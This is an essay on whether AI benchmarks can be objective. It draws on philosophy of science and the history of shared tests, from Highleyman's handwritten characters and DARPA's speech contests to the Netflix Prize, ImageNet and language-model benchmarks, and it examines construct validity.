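# Can AI evaluations be objective? Benchmarks, competition and the case for broader assessment

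## What a benchmark is, and what it would mean for one to be objective

Developers, buyers and governments judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items and a scoring rule that a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and uses to compare systems. The items can be almost anything with an answer, such as exam questions, photographs to label or pairs of sentences to compare. ImageNet, for example, tests whether a program can name the objects in a huge collection of photographs, and GLUE is a set of exercises in understanding English.

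*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as data and a metric, a claim that the two together represent "one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities", and a community that has adopted them as a shared basis for comparison. A set of questions with a marking scheme therefore becomes a benchmark only when other people start using it. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how casually that can happen. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient, the team's model does well and attracts citations, and from then on anyone who wants to claim an improvement has to use the same dataset.

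The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number, usually by marking each answer right or wrong and then averaging. Marking requires ground truth, meaning the answers or labels that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. Ground truth may be a physical fact, or it may only be a label that a few annotators agreed on. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores, and the best published result at a given time is the state of the art.

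People usually care about a benchmark score because of what they can infer from it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) distinguishes reports of an observation, such as "system X scored 70% on this arithmetic test", from statements about a construct, such as "system X is poor at arithmetic". A construct is an attribute, like reasoning or safety, that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct. A test can be reliable, giving the same score on every run, and still measure the wrong thing. No simple check can establish validity, so researchers have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence.

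Actionability is how readily a result supports a decision, such as what to train, fund, buy or release. Burden and colleagues include this purpose in their definition of AI evaluation, which they say should inform choices about how people use a system. But a result can be easy to act on without being valid. A hospital manager who reads that one model scored 84 and another 82 can easily choose between them, regardless of what the test measured.

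### A medical test with 1,000 questions

Suppose that some researchers publish a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Model A picks the option in the answer key 840 times and model B does so 820 times. The leaderboard shows A at 84% and B at 82%. The example is invented, but every real benchmark involves choices like these:

| Decision | What the researchers did | What they could have done |
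|---|---|---|
| Construct | Medical knowledge | Diagnosis, or advising patients |
| Source of questions | Specialists at one teaching hospital wrote them | Draw them from patients' records |
| Form of answer | One option out of four | Free text, with doctors as markers |
| Ground truth | Majority vote of five specialists | What later happened to the patient |
| Metric | One point for a match, nothing otherwise | A deduction for wrong answers |
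| Weights | Every question counts the same | Emergencies count for more |
| Test set-up (prompts, tools, time, computing budget, software) | One attempt, no web search | Several attempts, search allowed |
| Reporting | One overall percentage | A result for each field of medicine |

Raji and colleagues borrow David Schlangen's distinction between defining a task by a description ("answer medical questions correctly") and defining it by a list of inputs with their right outputs. Many different tests could fit the description, but a list of 1,000 questions with an answer key specifies only one. In machine learning, the list usually ends up defining the task.

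Some of these choices, such as how to weight the questions, could reverse the ranking. Suppose 900 of the questions concern routine care and 100 concern emergencies. A gets 780 of the routine questions and 60 of the emergency questions right, while B gets 735 and 85. The totals are still 840 and 820, but A leads by 5 percentage points on routine care and trails by 25 on emergencies. If emergencies carry a share *w* of the total, A's overall lead in points is 5(1 − *w*) − 25*w* = 5 − 30*w*. Counting every question equally sets *w* at 0.1, and A wins by 2 points. A and B tie when *w* is one sixth, and B wins when it is higher. The weight of 0.1 came from how many emergency questions the specialists happened to write, and nobody decided that emergencies make up a tenth of medicine.

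The answer key can also change the ranking. Suppose the five specialists split three to two on 30 of the questions, and A agreed with the majority on 27 of those and B on only 3. Without those 30 questions, A has 813 right out of 970, or 83.8%, and B has 817, or 84.2%, so B leads. The original gap of 20 questions might also be due to chance in which questions were drawn.

### Four meanings of "objective"

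Whether a leaderboard result is objective depends on what "objective" means. A defender of the leaderboard could fairly call the result objective because both models faced the same questions and a computer marked their answers against the same key. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes four conceptions of objectivity and reports serious objections to each. The philosopher Heather Douglas holds that the various senses support one another in places but have no common core. In *The Image of Objectivity*, the historians Daston and Galison (1992) argue that the word has come to combine several ideals with separate origins, and that people now apply it to "everything from empirical reliability to procedural correctness to emotional detachment".

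### True to something real

In the simplest sense, a claim is objective if it correctly describes a fact that does not depend on who is looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a day in Durham that feels hot to someone from the north-east of England but may feel cold to a Mexican. Both will accept that it was 21°C.

The medical score easily passes a narrow version of this test, since A's answers did match the key 840 times. But people want to claim more widely that A knows more medicine than B, and the history of the thermometer shows why that is harder to support. A thermometer shows the length of a column of fluid, and whoever reads it has to assume some relation between length and temperature. Early investigators could not check that assumption without a thermometer they already knew to be accurate. Mercury, air and water also gave different readings between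 the freezing and boiling points, so they could not all be expanding evenly. According to the philosopher Hasok Chang, the investigators settled on air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. This gave them a reliable instrument but did not prove that it tracked the true temperature.

The makers of a medical benchmark face a similar problem. They assume that the number of right answers rises with medical knowledge, but they have no independent measure of medical knowledge to check this against. Their position is arguably harder than that of the thermometer makers, who at least had two fixed points. If five medical benchmarks all rank A above B, their agreement is some evidence that A knows more medicine, but all five could share a fault.

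Benchmarks also have a problem that the physicist Pierre Duhem raised about experiments in general. When a prediction fails, the theory may be false, or one of the many side assumptions behind the test may be. If model B's answer is marked wrong, B may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have written "the second option" when the marking program accepted only a letter.

### Free of value judgements

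Values can enter research when scientists choose a problem, gather evidence, accept a conclusion, or use the results. Almost everyone accepts them in choosing problems and using results, but their role in the other two stages is disputed. The value-free ideal holds that scientists should keep moral, political and personal values out of gathering evidence and accepting conclusions, but may use cognitive values, such as accuracy and simplicity.

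Richard Rudner published the best-known argument against the ideal in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. If regulators wrongly pass a drug as safe, some people die of its side effects, while others die from lack of treatment if regulators wrongly reject it. Data on the drug can't settle how to weigh those deaths against each other.

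The metric of the medical test contains the same sort of judgement. Suppose that A answers every question and gets 160 wrong, while B declines to answer 100 and gets 80 wrong. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, A scores 840 − 160*k* and B scores 820 − 80*k*, and the two are equal when *k* is 0.25. Anyone who would deduct more than a quarter of a point for a wrong medical answer should therefore rank B first. The published metric sets *k* at zero, which is itself a value judgement that a wrong answer is no worse than an admission of not knowing.

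Philosophers have offered two ways round Rudner's argument. Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists report how strong the evidence is instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. The testers could similarly publish the counts of right, wrong and declined answers and let each hospital choose its own *k*. This would be an improvement, though there would be no single ranking until somebody chose a value. Isaac Levi pointed out that a profession can fix its standards in advance, as with the convention of rejecting a hypothesis at the 5% significance level, so that individual scientists need not make value judgements. But the profession still makes a value judgement when it sets the convention.

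Douglas objects that values enter much earlier than either reply allows. She cites studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts often disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and in choosing a stricter or laxer classification they had to consider the consequences of underestimating the danger. The 30 disputed medical questions are like those tissue samples. If three specialists would send a patient home and two would admit her, a cautious test-maker might well side with the two. Torsten Wilholt, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), holds that people who rely on other researchers' findings also rely on those researchers' sense of which errors matter most. A hospital that buys model A because of the 84% is relying on the test-maker's sense of this, probably without knowing it.

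These criticisms have not ruled out the value-free ideal. Its critics do not agree on which values are harmless and which corrupt the work, and the entry on scientific objectivity says the ideal may still serve as a first approximation.

### Produced by fixed rules

People who call a leaderboard objective often mean that it was produced by following fixed rules that leave no room for personal judgement. This is procedural objectivity. Daston and Galison study an early form of it, which they call mechanical objectivity, in scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books from which anatomists or botanists learned what a normal liver or a given flower looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose or composed a typical specimen and took pride in the judgement this required. By the later nineteenth century, their successors had come to distrust their own judgement and turned to photographs,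 tracings and other routines that would "replace individual volition and discretion". The older atlas makers had cared intensely about accuracy without being objective in this sense. Accuracy and objectivity could conflict, because a faithful photograph of one odd specimen may be a poor guide to the rest.

Francis Galton's composite portraits are the closest parallel to a benchmark score. In 1878 Galton exposed a single photographic plate to the faces of several criminals in turn, to obtain the criminal type without relying on an artist's imagination, and he praised the result for its "mechanical precision". The averaging was mechanical, but someone had chosen the faces, and Galton allowed for varying each face's exposure time. An overall percentage is a similar composite, in which the questions correspond to the faces and their weights to the exposure times.

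The historian of science Theodore Porter explains the demand for rules in his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). On UCLA's *Theodore Porter* page, he summarises quantitative objectivity as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective". His later article, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), sets aside the use of "objective" to mean "true" and argues that people insist on impersonal rules where they do not trust one another. His plainest example is tax. A state could ask its citizens to contribute their fair share, or let wise officials set a sum for each, but the citizens would plead hardship and the officials would soon come under suspicion. States therefore use a tax code, which gets longer as accountants hunt for loopholes.

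Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. From 1936 the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before work could begin. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, attacked the Corps's figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, calculated benefits by a different method. When both agencies wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, their methods gave contradictory results, and they fought for more than a decade. Quantifying the benefits had not been enough to produce agreement, and the solution was for everyone to use the same method.

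This explains much of the appeal of benchmarks. Competing companies have good reason to doubt each other's descriptions of their own models, and a common test lets them compare models without trusting each other. The medical test does very well by this standard, since anyone with the two models, the questions and the marking program should be able to reproduce the scores of 840 and 820. But Porter's warning about accountancy, that an air of routine computation can hide "many surreptitious acts of judgment", also applies here. People used their judgement to set the medical test's answer key and weights before the computer marked anything.

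### Able to survive criticism

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that data do not determine which theory to accept. They count as evidence for a theory only given background assumptions, and personal or social values can enter through those assumptions unnoticed. Her remedy is criticism within a community, because assumptions that one person misses may be obvious to somebody else. She sets four conditions a community must meet for its agreement to count as knowledge. It needs public forums for criticism. Its beliefs must change over time in response to that criticism. It needs public standards that critics can appeal to and that are themselves open to challenge. And it needs equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement does not come from power or from excluding people. Longino adds that this last condition does not give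 everyone, whatever their training, an equal say on every matter.

For the medical test, this might mean a public page where anyone can dispute an answer, a written statement of what makes an answer correct, and an answer key that does change when an objection is good. It would also mean listening to people other than the five specialists. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, warns that assumptions shared by all members of a community will escape criticism, however lively the debate inside it. Suppose the specialists all agree that a patient with signs of a stroke needs a brain scan at once. That is correct at their hospital, but a nurse at a clinic four hours' drive from the nearest scanner would need different advice, and might be the first to notice that the question assumes a scanner is nearby.

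Some critics doubt that this is objectivity at all. Freedman (2009) argues that Longino ends up with agreement about context-dependent standards, and that her reason for wanting diverse investigators is political, though she presents it as epistemic. Others ask whether non-scientists should have as much authority as scientists, and point out that a more democratic science is not guaranteed to produce more reliable theories. Longino does not claim that it is. A community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong about strokes, but it would have a better chance of discovering its mistake.

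### How the senses come apart

Small changes to the medical test make it more objective in one sense and less so in another. Suppose new research overturns the standard treatment for a common condition and nobody updates the answer key. Every laboratory can still reproduce the scores of 840 and 820 exactly, so the procedure is as objective as before, but outdated answers to the questions on that condition are now marked correct.

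Or suppose the researchers drop multiple choice and ask three experienced doctors to read and grade fifty long consultations with each model. The grades may well reflect real medical skill more closely, but three other doctors might have graded differently. And if one of the original three owns shares in the company behind model A, hardly anyone will believe the result.

A test-maker could also set *k*, the deduction for wrong answers, through a year of open debate among doctors, nurses and patients. The resulting metric would deliberately include a value judgement. It would still be a fixed rule, and it would have withstood more criticism than a *k* of zero that nobody had discussed.

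If the researchers keep the questions private, companies cannot train their models on them. The scores may then give a truer picture of what the models can do, but the nurse cannot see the question about the scanner.

### What critics and defenders hold

Critics such as Raji and colleagues argue that a finite, particular dataset cannot represent a general ability such as understanding language, though they do not deny that benchmarks are useful. Orr and Kang add that competition has turned datasets with arbitrary origins into accepted measures of progress. These critics think the field has come to value sound measurement less than numbers that people can act on and compete over, and that evaluation should be broader and accountable to the people AI systems affect.

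Defenders of benchmarks argue that when the questions and conditions stay constant, differences in scores come from the systems and not from the testers. Burden and colleagues, who also list the drawbacks, say that benchmarks compare systems on equal terms, provide clear metrics that anyone can follow over time, and are transparent because the test is published. Defenders prefer a narrow test that rivals can rerun to a richer assessment that outsiders have to take on trust.

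## How testing AI became a competition

In the 1950s and 1960s, several American laboratories were building machines to read printed or handwritten characters, but they could not rerun each other's tests because each laboratory used characters it had collected itself. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) shows how hard the results were to compare. A team at the Stanford Research Institute reported 80% correct on hand-printed characters scanned from paper. A team at the RAND Corporation reported 90–95% for a program that followed the strokes of a light pen. RAND's program could use the path of each stroke, while the Stanford one had only a grid of black and white squares, so nobody could tell from the percentages which team had the better method. John Munson, of the Stanford team, knew about the problem, but most projects served a single customer, such as the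 Post Office or the US Army, and there was little money for shared standards unless a funder insisted on them.

Orr and Kang explain how the field got from there to public leaderboards through three episodes about twenty years apart: a shared dataset, a government testing programme and a million-dollar prize.

### Highleyman's characters

At Bell Labs, W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky built a scanner that turned handwriting into punched cards. They asked 50 people to write the 26 letters and ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters. In 1960 they tested a method that W. W. Bledsoe and I. Browning had published the year before. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6%. The method did better than blind guessing among 36 characters, which would score about 3%, but it was too inaccurate to use for reading forms.

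The drop was smaller than the retest suggested. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reports that Bledsoe answered that the dataset was too small for the method. He then ran the method on Highleyman's characters himself and got about 40% of them right, double what the Bell Labs pair had found and roughly half the original claim. Another engineer, C. K. Chow, used a different method on the same data and got 58.3% right. The original claim did not hold up outside its authors' own data, but the Bell Labs figure of 19.6% was probably due in part to how the pair ran the test.

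In his reply, Bledsoe also trained the program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. A program that has simply stored its training examples can recognise all of them and still be unable to read a stranger's handwriting, which testing on new writers reveals. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split of a dataset into a training part and a test part, which is now standard practice.

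Other laboratories asked for the data, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to mail it to anyone who paid for copying and postage. Researchers used it as their standard, although he had called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and written that a formal one should be better thought out and more complete.

The retest came three years before the offer, so an independent tester with fresh characters was enough to discredit the claim of 78.4%. Sharing the characters let Bledsoe respond with a number of his own and made it possible to compare Chow's method with Bledsoe's. But it also meant that methods were now judged by how well they read the handwriting of 50 particular people.

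### A test for funders who had stopped trusting the field

The people paying for AI research mostly could not check it, although researchers could check each other's work. From the early 1960s, the main American funder of AI was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Its computing director, J. C. R. Licklider, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), which draws on archives and 45 interviews, a few elite groups received millions of dollars with hardly any conditions, starting with $2.2 million for MIT in 1963. Even in the 1980s, DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge what they were funding. The grantees had an unwritten rule against embarrassing one another in front of a manager, so managers had to go by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

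Some outsiders had concluded long before that the field was selling nonsense. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." Apart from one attempt in the early 1970s, funding for speech recognition largely stopped until the mid-1980s. Soon afterwards the rest of AI lost credibility too, when expert systems (programs of if-then rules handwritten by specialists) failed to do what their sellers had promised.

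In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Every team would work on the same task, and DARPA would score their programs on recordings they had never seen. The most accurate program would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first round in 1987. Other histories also credit Wayne with the idea. The arrangement, which became known as the Common Task Framework, combined a precisely defined task, common data and a numerical measure of success. NIST, the US standards institute, produced the data and acted as a neutral scorer.

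Two teams entered the first round. Carnegie Mellon University submitted a system based on hand-written rules about language. The company BBN submitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical program that uses many examples to estimate which words most likely produced a series of sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, to general surprise, and won easily the following year, when five more teams joined. Koch and Peterson concede that the metric was crude. It counted correct words without considering how common a word was or how much it mattered to the sentence. But it settled which approach transcribed speech more accurately, which years of argument had not done. The linguists could still say that the winner explained nothing about language, but DARPA had not asked for such an explanation.

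According to the computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *fairness and machine learning* (2021), funding returned because the scheme was "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and produced graphs of progress that managers could show to sponsors. As in Porter's cases of taxes and dams, a fixed rule replaced trust. Managers no longer had to judge how a project was going by taking an engineer's word for it or watching the other grantees' faces.

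Neither government agencies nor researchers liked the evaluations at first. Some agencies repeated Pierce's joke that "you can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure". Researchers complained that it was like "being in first grade again", because they were told exactly what to do and then tested repeatedly. They had also lost substantial freedom, because DARPA now chose the problems and broke them into tasks, and it invited company laboratories to compete with the universities. Yet researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour on data they had set aside, keeping whatever change raised the score. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

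A team could raise its score on the TIMIT speech data for years without learning how its program coped with a foreign accent. The collection, which DARPA funded in 1986, contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who read ten sentences each. Most of them worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or with speech or hearing difficulties, but left them off the published disc. Barocas and colleagues find it unsurprising that early speech recognisers worked much less well for some racial groups than for others.

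### The Netflix Prize

By the 1990s, researchers were using the method without DARPA. A graduate student, David Aha, had begun putting datasets online in 1987 so that researchers could compare results on the same tasks. Conferences ran their own contests, some with company sponsors. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun kept an informal leaderboard for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on his personal web page. In February 1999, the error rates listed there ranged from 12% for the simplest method to 0.7% for the best.

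Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, turned this kind of rivalry into a public event. Its customers rated films from one to five stars, and a program called Cinematch used the ratings to recommend other films. In October 2006, when its engineers had run out of ways to improve Cinematch, the company offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than the program did. It released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. If every customer had rated every film, there would have been about 8.5 billion ratings, so the contestants could see little more than 1% of the possible ratings and had to predict some of the rest.

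Netflix withheld about three million ratings as the test and split them into two halves. Scores on one half appeared on a public leaderboard throughout the contest, and scores on the other half decided the winner. Netflix kept the second half hidden because teams that submit often enough can find out by trial and error which changes raise their public score. Some of those changes will fit only the quirks of the ratings used for the leaderboard and will not help on ratings that nobody has been able to probe. Orr and Kang report that about 40,000 teams formed, while Barocas and colleagues count 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams.

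In June 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team led by researchers at AT&T, passed the 10% mark, and it later won the prize. Netflix never used the winning system. According to Orr and Kang, the system blended 104 algorithms from several groups using a neural network, and Netflix engineers later wrote that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". The business had also changed since Netflix began streaming films in 2007. The company could now see what people watched, where they paused and whether they finished, and predicting what would keep them watching had become more useful than predicting their star ratings.

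Orr and Kang treat the unused winning entry as a sign that the leaderboard had replaced usefulness as the goal. That is fair to the final stretch of the contest, but the contest also had lasting value because it established matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers. In its simplest form, it predicts a rating as *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + …, where the *p*s belong to the customer and the *q*s to the film. If *p*₁ is how much a customer likes slapstick and *q*₁ is how much slapstick the film contains, high values of both raise the predicted rating. The program finds the numbers from the ratings, and they need not have such clear meanings. Researchers had proposed the technique for films in 1998, but it attracted little attention. Barocas and colleagues credit the clear leaderboard and the credible dataset with showing that it beat the usual methods.

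The contest also put customers' privacy at risk, which its scoring did not measure. Netflix had replaced customers' names with numbers, but the researchers Narayanan and Shmatikov identified some of the customers by matching their ratings with reviews on the film website IMDB. Lawsuits and a federal inquiry followed, and Netflix cancelled a second contest it had already announced. Other companies still liked the format, and Kaggle, founded in 2010, has run hundreds of such competitions.

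### ImageNet

The ImageNet competition, which changed the direction of AI research, ran every year from 2010, the year Kaggle started, to 2017. ImageNet's makers took nouns from a dictionary database, searched the web for pictures of each and paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check whether the pictures matched the nouns. The competition used part of this collection, with 1,000 categories. More than 100 were breeds of dog, partly because researchers at the time wanted to see whether programs could tell very similar things apart. Only three were kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

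In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of any rival. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, had been out of fashion, partly because of older benchmarks. On LeCun's 1999 leaderboard the best neural network made 0.7% errors and the best support vector machine, a newer method, made 0.8%. The difference was only ten digits in 10,000, and many researchers preferred support vector machines for their more attractive mathematics. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989. The main novelty was that it ran on graphics cards, which allowed it to have 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network.

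The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says there was a stigma around deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). He thinks it took striking results on a test everybody understood to change people's minds, and that without such tests this might have taken many more years. ImageNet, like the speech contest of 1987, made researchers take seriously a method they had looked down on.

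### Language models

From about 2018, attention moved from pictures to language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. A language model can attempt almost any task a user can describe in words, so developers began to report results on dozens of tests at once. When Google introduced its Gemini models in 2023, it gave results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best results yet on 30 of them. It also reported the first score above human level on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that technology executives now recite their models' MMLU scores to shareholders.

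These announcements look like the older contests but lack two of their safeguards, independent scoring and secret test data. DARPA scored programs on recordings the teams had never heard, and Netflix kept its final three million ratings to itself. Google ran Gemini's tests and published the results itself. The MMLU questions were public, so the web text used to train a model may have included some of them, a possibility the Gemini team acknowledged. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading benchmarks were largely saturated by mid-2026, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly separate them. Developers usually respond by making harder benchmarks.

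### Rigour and monoculture

Orr and Kang conclude from this history that benchmarking "prioritizes actionability and competition over construct validity". Their three episodes support different parts of that claim. Highleyman's characters show the neglect of validity, since they became a standard even though he said they were incomplete. DARPA's scheme shows the demand for actionable results most clearly, because the score decided who got the grant. The Netflix Prize shows the influence of competition, but it is weaker evidence about validity. Its test did measure how well entries predicted star ratings, as Netflix said, and the company then found that it needed something else. Orr and Kang also say they picked striking cases and may have missed fields, such as voice synthesis and music generation, where evaluation developed differently.

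Koch and Peterson focus on how the scores changed research itself. In most sciences, they argue, a result gains acceptance slowly, as other scientists weigh its accuracy against its simplicity, its cost and how much it explains. Benchmarking replaced much of this with accuracy alone. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that need little data stand out. Tables of final scores have largely replaced them. And if good journals and conferences expect a state-of-the-art result, the safest plan for a young researcher is to improve the current best system slightly. After 2012 that system was nearly always a neural network, and the surest way to improve it was to make it bigger, which led to what Koch and Peterson call a monoculture.

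They support this with a count of 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while output on other methods stayed roughly flat. Flat output doesn't mean that researchers abandoned those methods, but Koch and Peterson reply that in a field growing this fast it means a shrinking share. A stronger objection to blaming benchmarks is that decision trees, support vector machines and several other families of methods all flourished under benchmarking for 25 years after DARPA's first contest. Koch and Peterson accept this, but argue that the field narrowed only when large datasets and fast chips gave one method a lead that grew with spending, and when the companies that owned the data and the chips became the field's main backers.

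Researchers may also have dropped the other methods because those methods worked less well. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht (the co-author of the account of Highleyman's data) used an award speech to complain that deep learning had turned into "alchemy", with results that nobody could explain. LeCun answered that giving up methods that work because the theory is missing is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Koch and Peterson say it is impossible to know whether the field would have learned more without its monoculture. They even allow that competing on commercial tasks brought researchers closer to general AI than free exploration had.

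Hardt goes further in defence of benchmarks, while accepting nearly all the criticisms of them. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", since researchers broke the statistical rules by reusing public test sets thousands of times and still made real progress. This may be partly because rankings of models tend to carry over to new data even where the scores do not. Barocas and colleagues add that researchers who report results on a well-known dataset cannot have picked the data to make their method look good. The statistician David Donoho makes a similar case for shared data, shared code and open challenges, which let anyone easily check a result and build on it.

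Lotfi and colleagues accept these benefits and ask what happens to ideas that score badly at first. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but older statistical systems led the field until about 2014. By then engineers had spent years tuning the older systems, and a new approach had to match all that work before reviewers would take it seriously. The benchmarks correctly showed that neural translation was worse on the computers of 1997, and they promptly showed when it became better. But the 1997 ranking was a poor guide to which approach deserved another ten years of work.

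## From a concept to a test: does the score measure what it names?

Netflix said that its test measured how well programs predicted star ratings, and it did. Language-model benchmarks are often named after broader concepts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and found that 18.5% dealt with reasoning and 8.1% with alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. Nobody can directly observe how well a model reasons, so the makers of a reasoning benchmark have to choose something they can observe to stand for it.

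GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems, scores models on their final answers. A model gets a point each time its number exactly matches the key, and the percentage of matches serves as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Whether it is a good measure depends on decisions that most readers of the score never see.

### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, sort these decisions into four levels, adapting a 2001 scheme by Adcock and Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "reasoning". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, specifying which observable things count. The instrument is whatever does the measuring, including the questions, the markers' instructions and the scoring rule. Applying the instrument to a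 system gives the measurements.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups, which a company might want to keep out of a chatbot's answers. The background concept covers every group and every notion of what is demeaning. A team might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to text that dehumanises or offends them or threatens their sense of security or dignity. Two readers could still disagree about whether a sentence fits that description, so the team lists patterns that researchers connect with demeaning language, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. This makes the definition precise enough to measure. The score is the total number of times these patterns occur in an answer, so two animal comparisons and one disease comparison give a score of 3.

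The team still has to choose who does the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, and members of the three groups may notice insults that other people miss. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, probably cost least but may need more training. All need written instructions with examples and counterexamples. The team also has to choose which of the chatbot's answers to examine. A sample from children's homework sessions would give a poor idea of how it talks to adults about politics.

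Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instrument partly so that more people can debate the definition. Someone with a disability could object, without reading any code, that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". An auditor may find a different fault, such as a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total, but fixing that bug would not address the objection.

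Machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, offer only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped to build them had to rely on their own ideas. They may have disagreed, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. People use the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath to judge mathematical reasoning, but MATH was designed to test "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath was designed with AI's potential contributions to mathematical research in mind.

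Specialists disagree about the definitions of even long-established tasks. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology, most of them academic researchers, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines each of eight tasks. No task got a 6 from everyone. For sentiment analysis, which usually means deciding whether a text is positive or negative, the ratings ran from 2 to 6. Machine translation seemed better defined, but the respondents thought poorly of its metrics. Researchers can replace a poor translation metric, but no sentiment metric will satisfy people who disagree about what sentiment is.

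### Tests of "general" ability

The difficulty is worst with very broad words. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, interpret Raji and colleagues as objecting to tests of general language understanding because a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE, does not meet that condition.

Adding more questions doesn't solve this. Someone testing two-digit addition can list all 8,100 possible sums and draw a fair sample. No such list exists for language understanding, so nobody can tell whether a million questions are a fair sample of it.

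One defence of benchmarks is that measurement often makes vague concepts precise, as it did with temperature. Benchmarks do change how researchers think about a task. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, shifted the field's idea of question answering from searching for information to answering questions about a given passage. This may not have been an improvement, since people who ask a chatbot a question seldom supply the passage that contains the answer. Benchmark makers need some reason to trust their measure, as thermometer makers had in the agreement among air thermometers.

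### What counts as evidence of validity

Content evidence concerns how fully a test covers the ability it names. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students take it without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles long, awkward numbers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release about the same review, makes a similar point about medicine. A model may do well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, but doctors do much more than pass exams.

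Criterion evidence compares a score with something people already trust or ultimately care about. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss whether accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems predicts accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions. If it does, a teacher could use the Olympiad score to choose a model for a linear algebra course, even if nobody can say exactly what ability it measures. Defenders of benchmarks have some evidence of this kind. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that when a new training method raises scores on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new and real-world tasks too, although high scores have not always meant reliable performance in use.

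Two tests of the same thing should also roughly agree, and such agreement is convergent evidence. Benchmarks in theoretical physics currently disagree. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems, and the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex software, solved 49. Pass rates on some other physics benchmarks are lower, although Chandra and colleagues judged by inspection that their problems were harder on average. The disagreement alone doesn't show which test to correct. The tests may measure different skills, or some of the lower scores may come from faulty marking, which other researchers have reported in this field.

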